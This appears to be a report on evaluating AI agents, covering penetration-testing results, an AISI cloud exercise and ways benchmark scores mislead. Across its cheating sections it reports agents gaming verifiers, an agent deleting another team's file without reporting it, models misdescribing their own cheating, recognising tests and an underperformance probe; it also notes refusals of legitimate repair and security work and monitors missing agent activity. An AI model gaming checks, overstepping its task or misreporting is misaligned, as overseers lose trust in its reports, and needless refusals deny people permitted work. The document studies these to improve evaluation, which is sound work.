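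| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

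The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the score. It also came second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone and on the number of valid findings.

The harness mattered far more on the live network than on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of the Cybench challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a simpler harness, but on the live network it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS could keep going by summarising its progress and starting again with a fresh context. Three other agents produced nothing. Claude Code and another harness refused the task, and Incalmo, which had helped models on simulated networks, stalled early because its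 fixed plan didn't suit this network.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would have avoided, such as reporting a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through one such interface, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems on the same system and moved on. But working from a command line helped it on an old server whose web page wouldn't load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS found its weakness.

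Lin and colleagues then chose four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints of varying detail. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They conclude that it had the technical skill to exploit the weaknesses but often failed to recognise them. Similarly, agents in diagnosis tests often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 the abstract gives for a professional. The abstract's figure of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS is for the version that used GPT-5, which scored less than half as much as the best professional. Prices and models have both changed since 2025, and current agents would probably perform better at a lower cost.

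Even this live test lacked a real defence, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Security tests usually last one or two weeks, and the professionals might have found much more in that time. Each agent was also tested on only one network, so small differences in score don't mean much.

The researchers watched every agent throughout and saw none leave the permitted network. But in other security evaluations, agents have acted on real systems outside their task, as models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did in the summer of 2026.

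### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same configuration and monitoring as the real platform but no real data or users. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information a researcher shouldn't be able to see.

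One model found a way to do this for less than £150 in tokens. It depended on five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI fixed the problem, along with several others the agents found.

This is good evidence that agents can combine several steps on a real configuration that nobody designed as a test. AISI describes what the agents found but not how many attempts it took, so this isn't a success rate. The £150 also leaves out the engineers' time, which was important. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to start with, but it produced so many exaggerated or mistaken warnings that it took the most human time. Letting agents test the running system gave more conclusive results, because an agent could show that a weakness was exploitable.

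The exercise also provides limited evidence of how real monitoring responds to agents. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Whether defenders can stop an agent may therefore depend a lot on which monitoring tools they use and whether someone acts on the alerts.

### What carries over to repair

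Security tests are an imperfect guide to how well an agent will repair systems. An agent looking for weaknesses can fail many times and still be useful if it finds one, but a repair agent has to fix the particular fault that customers are complaining about without damaging anything else. When ARTEMIS submitted a false finding, somebody had to spend time checking it, whereas an agent with permission to change a live shop could act on a similar error and cause an outage.

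*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that most work on automated network defenders tests them only in simulators, often because the simulators are too abstract for the agents to transfer easily to a real network. *ARENA* (2026) proposes measuring how well a defender transfers by keeping the attacker the same and changing the network. If the defender then does much worse, the new network is the likely reason.

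The same method would work for repair agents. Researchers could put one fault, such as a wrong cache password, into several companies' test systems and measure how much the success rate varies between them. An operator could also give an agent read-only access to diagnose real incidents while engineers handle them as usual, then compare its diagnoses with the causes the engineers confirmed. The success rate would be meaningful only if the operator counted every incident in a set period, including those where the agent gave up or found nothing.

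## What can make a benchmark score misleading

A benchmark can pass an agent that didn't complete the task or fail one that did. Scores also depend on time limits, crashes, refusals, and how much information about the system was in the model's training data. Evaluators have measured many of these effects, and some are larger than the score gaps between leading models.

### Checking the verifier in both directions

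Careful evaluators test a task's verifier before they use the task. They submit a solution they know to be correct, and if it fails, either the task or the verifier is broken. They also run an agent that does nothing, and if it passes, the verifier isn't checking whether the task was done.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a task that would probably have failed this check. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without making the return. The verifier expects an unchanged database, so it counts the run as a success. An agent that did nothing would also leave the database unchanged.

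A task can also break after its release. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks, and in 43 percent of them something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Language models were unreliable at spotting these cases, so they reran the reference solutions instead. Fu and colleagues repeat both halves of the check in every experiment because tasks can break over time.

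Even a verifier that passes the two-way check can reject a good solution that differs from the reference. One Terminal-Bench verifier required the agent to leave a database file identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. A verifier can also accept a bad solution. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8 percent of SWE-bench patches were counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests. Some evaluators therefore also have an agent try to pass without doing the work, and they repair the task if the agent succeeds.

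### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes cheat unprompted, by satisfying the verifier in a way the task doesn't allow. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 combinations of model and harness five attempts at each of 20 long programming tasks, then used a language model to check all 1,300 runs for cheating. The agent appeared to try cheating in 13.8 percent of runs, and in 10.2 percent it submitted work that contained a way around the verifier.

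None of those 132 submissions passed, so the cheating that Desai and colleagues detected didn't inflate the scores. They call their measured rates of cheating lower bounds, because both the verifier and the audit could have missed a trick that left no trace.

Cheating had a much larger effect in a test by the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5 percent of attempts at 23 security tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and four models cheated more when given some of these instructions.

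Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table adds figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

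| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash also ranked third on the diagnosis benchmark ITBench-AA in November. Its rate here doesn't show that it cheated on ITBench-AA, but it's a good reason to read its transcripts from that benchmark.

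A model's cheating rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict its rate on another. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted a way around the verifier in 26.0 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. In AISI's security tests, GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 11.4 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Decoder. The tasks differed, and AISI counted attempts, while the SWE-Marathon figures include only finished submissions.

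The measured cheating rate also depends on which model judges the runs. Fu and colleagues had four language models check the same 2,272 runs for cheating, using the same rubric. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0 percent of the runs as at least suspicious, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 20.2 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 68.3 percent. The models were more consistent in how they ranked the runs by suspiciousness, so much of the difference came from where each one set its threshold.

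Asking an agent about its cheating isn't a reliable way to detect it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI has people review the transcripts before it publishes capability results. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plants shortcuts that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This removes the need for a judge, but the program can't count cheating that doesn't use the planted shortcuts.

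### How to score a run that cheated

Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs honestly, fails 30 and cheats in 20. Its score is 50 percent if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 62.5 percent if they drop them and 70 percent if they count them as successes. An operator who needs honest work will want the 50 percent figure. But that figure may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks without cheating.

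This choice left METR (2026) without a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

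Dropping the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks it needed to fit the curve. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models.

### When experts disagree with the verdict

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5 percent:

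| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database and text checks | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 30.5% |

Grading programs made mistakes, just as language-model graders did. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels some flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The verifier marks this answer wrong because it looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

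A verifier's mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average score. In τ²-Bench, the verifier wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the agent's score was about 4.5 points too low even though nearly 10 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited only one agent on each benchmark, so their figures can't show whether the mistakes would change how agents rank against each other.

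They also ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench 23 times. It passed between 55 and 73 of the 95 tasks (57.9 to 76.8 percent). The standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, so two identical runs would typically differ by about six points. The ten-task gain that Du and colleagues reported on this benchmark could therefore be partly due to chance.

Some of the spread in scores between runs probably comes from the grading. LiveMCPBench uses language models to write new criteria each time it grades a task and to apply them, so the same work can be held to a stricter standard in one run than in another. Evaluators would have to grade the same transcripts repeatedly to measure this effect separately.

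An agent's score can vary between runs even when fixed tests grade the work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted. The researchers warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

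To reduce grading mistakes, Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which programs check facts, such as whether a record changed. A language model judges only qualities such as how well the agent communicated, and it can't overturn a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5 percent). In the other 19, it wrongly failed the run.

Those few mistakes still distorted the comparison between two models. Both the benchmark and the experts passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks. The benchmark passed GPT-4o-mini on 58 tasks, but the experts passed it on 64, so the true gap was two tasks instead of eight. Evaluators therefore need to check how well the benchmark agrees with people separately for each model they compare.

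### Refusals of legitimate work

Models may refuse a legitimate repair because it resembles an attack. An administrator who resets a password or inspects network traffic may use the same commands as an intruder. Fu and colleagues saw refusals on their repair tasks, although the agents were only restoring service. In *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, 233 of 9,308 runs (2.5 percent) ended in a refusal even though there was a clear and safe way to finish.

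Evaluators differ in how they count refusals. Fu and colleagues retry a refused task up to three times and record a failure only if the refusals continue. If an agent refused 20 percent of the time at random, it would refuse four times in a row in only 0.16 percent of cases. Its score would barely change, although a company using the agent would certainly notice if it refused one incident in five.

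*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, counts refused runs as failures in its pass@1 score for one benchmark and reports the refusal rate separately. Reporting both figures lets readers see how the agent performed as delivered and how much of its failure came from refusing.

### Time limits and crashes

More than half of the failed runs in Buchanan and colleagues' tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the time and memory limits from version 2 raised pass@1 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap in scores on version 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

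Buchanan and colleagues raised limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed. The new limits make the tasks possible, but an agent that has to find the solution may need much longer than a script that already contains it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results.

The test equipment can also fail. Of the 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs that Desai and colleagues examined, 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. Counting such crashes as failures makes the agent look worse than it is. But if evaluators rerun any failure they consider unfair, they give some agents extra chances. Fu and colleagues therefore decided before testing to retry crashes of the equipment or harness but count timeouts as failures.

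*InfraDev* (2026) excludes harness faults from its scores and counts them separately, but it scores an empty submission as zero. If it excluded empty submissions too, a model could raise its average by submitting nothing on hard tasks.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 never declared the job finished in 36 percent of its failures in Incident-Arena. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its provider, which apparently didn't supply enough capacity. These runs still counted as the model's failures, so its score may reflect the provider's capacity as much as the model's ability. Faulty equipment can also help an agent, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy may have done.

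### Systems the model already knows

A benchmark can't measure how well an agent explores an unknown system if the agent's model learned about that system in training. The demonstration shop that Clark and colleagues use is public, so a model may have already learned which services its checkout service calls.

Benchmark developers mostly try to prevent this problem instead of measuring it. Two of the three applications in Incident-Arena are public, so Fu and colleagues planted new faults in them and blocked the agents from code-hosting sites. The agents can't look up the answers or remember them from old bug reports, but they may still remember how the applications are structured.

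Fu and colleagues found no obvious benefit from such knowledge. Agents passed 38.2 percent of runs on the public business-management system and the same share on the chat service, which the researchers had built themselves. But every task on the business system had two faults, while many of the chat tasks had only one, so the added difficulty could have offset a benefit.

A better test would copy a public application, rename its services and settings, and plant the same fault in both versions. If agents did worse on the renamed copy, the difference would show how much they had relied on memory.

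Benchmark developers can also keep tasks private, as Gray Swan does, but then outsiders can't audit the verifier. Vaghasiya and colleagues found mistakes by reading tasks and transcripts. If developers publish some tasks and keep others of the same kind private, outsiders can audit the published ones, and scores on the two sets can be compared. Memorisation is a bigger problem when public tasks resemble one another, because a model that has seen one has partly seen the others. Many of the BFCL tasks that use the repeated tools Afsar found are similar in this way.

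### Agents that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an AUC of 0.83. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

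An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower its score. If it thinks nobody depends on the shop, it may restart the shop's database more readily than it would at a real company, or spend its time guessing what the verifier wants. It may also be more careful than usual because it expects somebody to check its work.

A model can recognise that it is being tested and still misunderstand the test. Forkast describes an assessment by Apollo Research of whether a model, apparently GPT-5.6 Sol, would deliberately underperform. In about 70 percent of the samples in which the model tried to work out what the test measured, it was completely wrong.

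Fu and colleagues write plain instructions, without the formatting typical of AI-written text, to make their tests look like real tasks. They don't report whether agents still recognised them as tests. Evaluators could check by asking the agent after each run to estimate the probability that the run was a test, though an agent that misreports its own cheating may not answer this reliably either.

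### What a report must state

Before anyone compares two scores, both reports should state:

- the versions of the benchmark, model and harness, and the reasoning setting
- the number of runs per task and how much the total varied when evaluators repeated the whole test
- the limits on time, memory and tokens, and how many runs reached them
- the number of refusals, crashes and cheated runs, and how each affected the score
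- how evaluators looked for cheating, including which model or people judged it
- whether every task passed the two-way check, and how often people agreed with the verdicts for each model
- which tasks and applications were public before the model's training ended, and whether the agent had internet access
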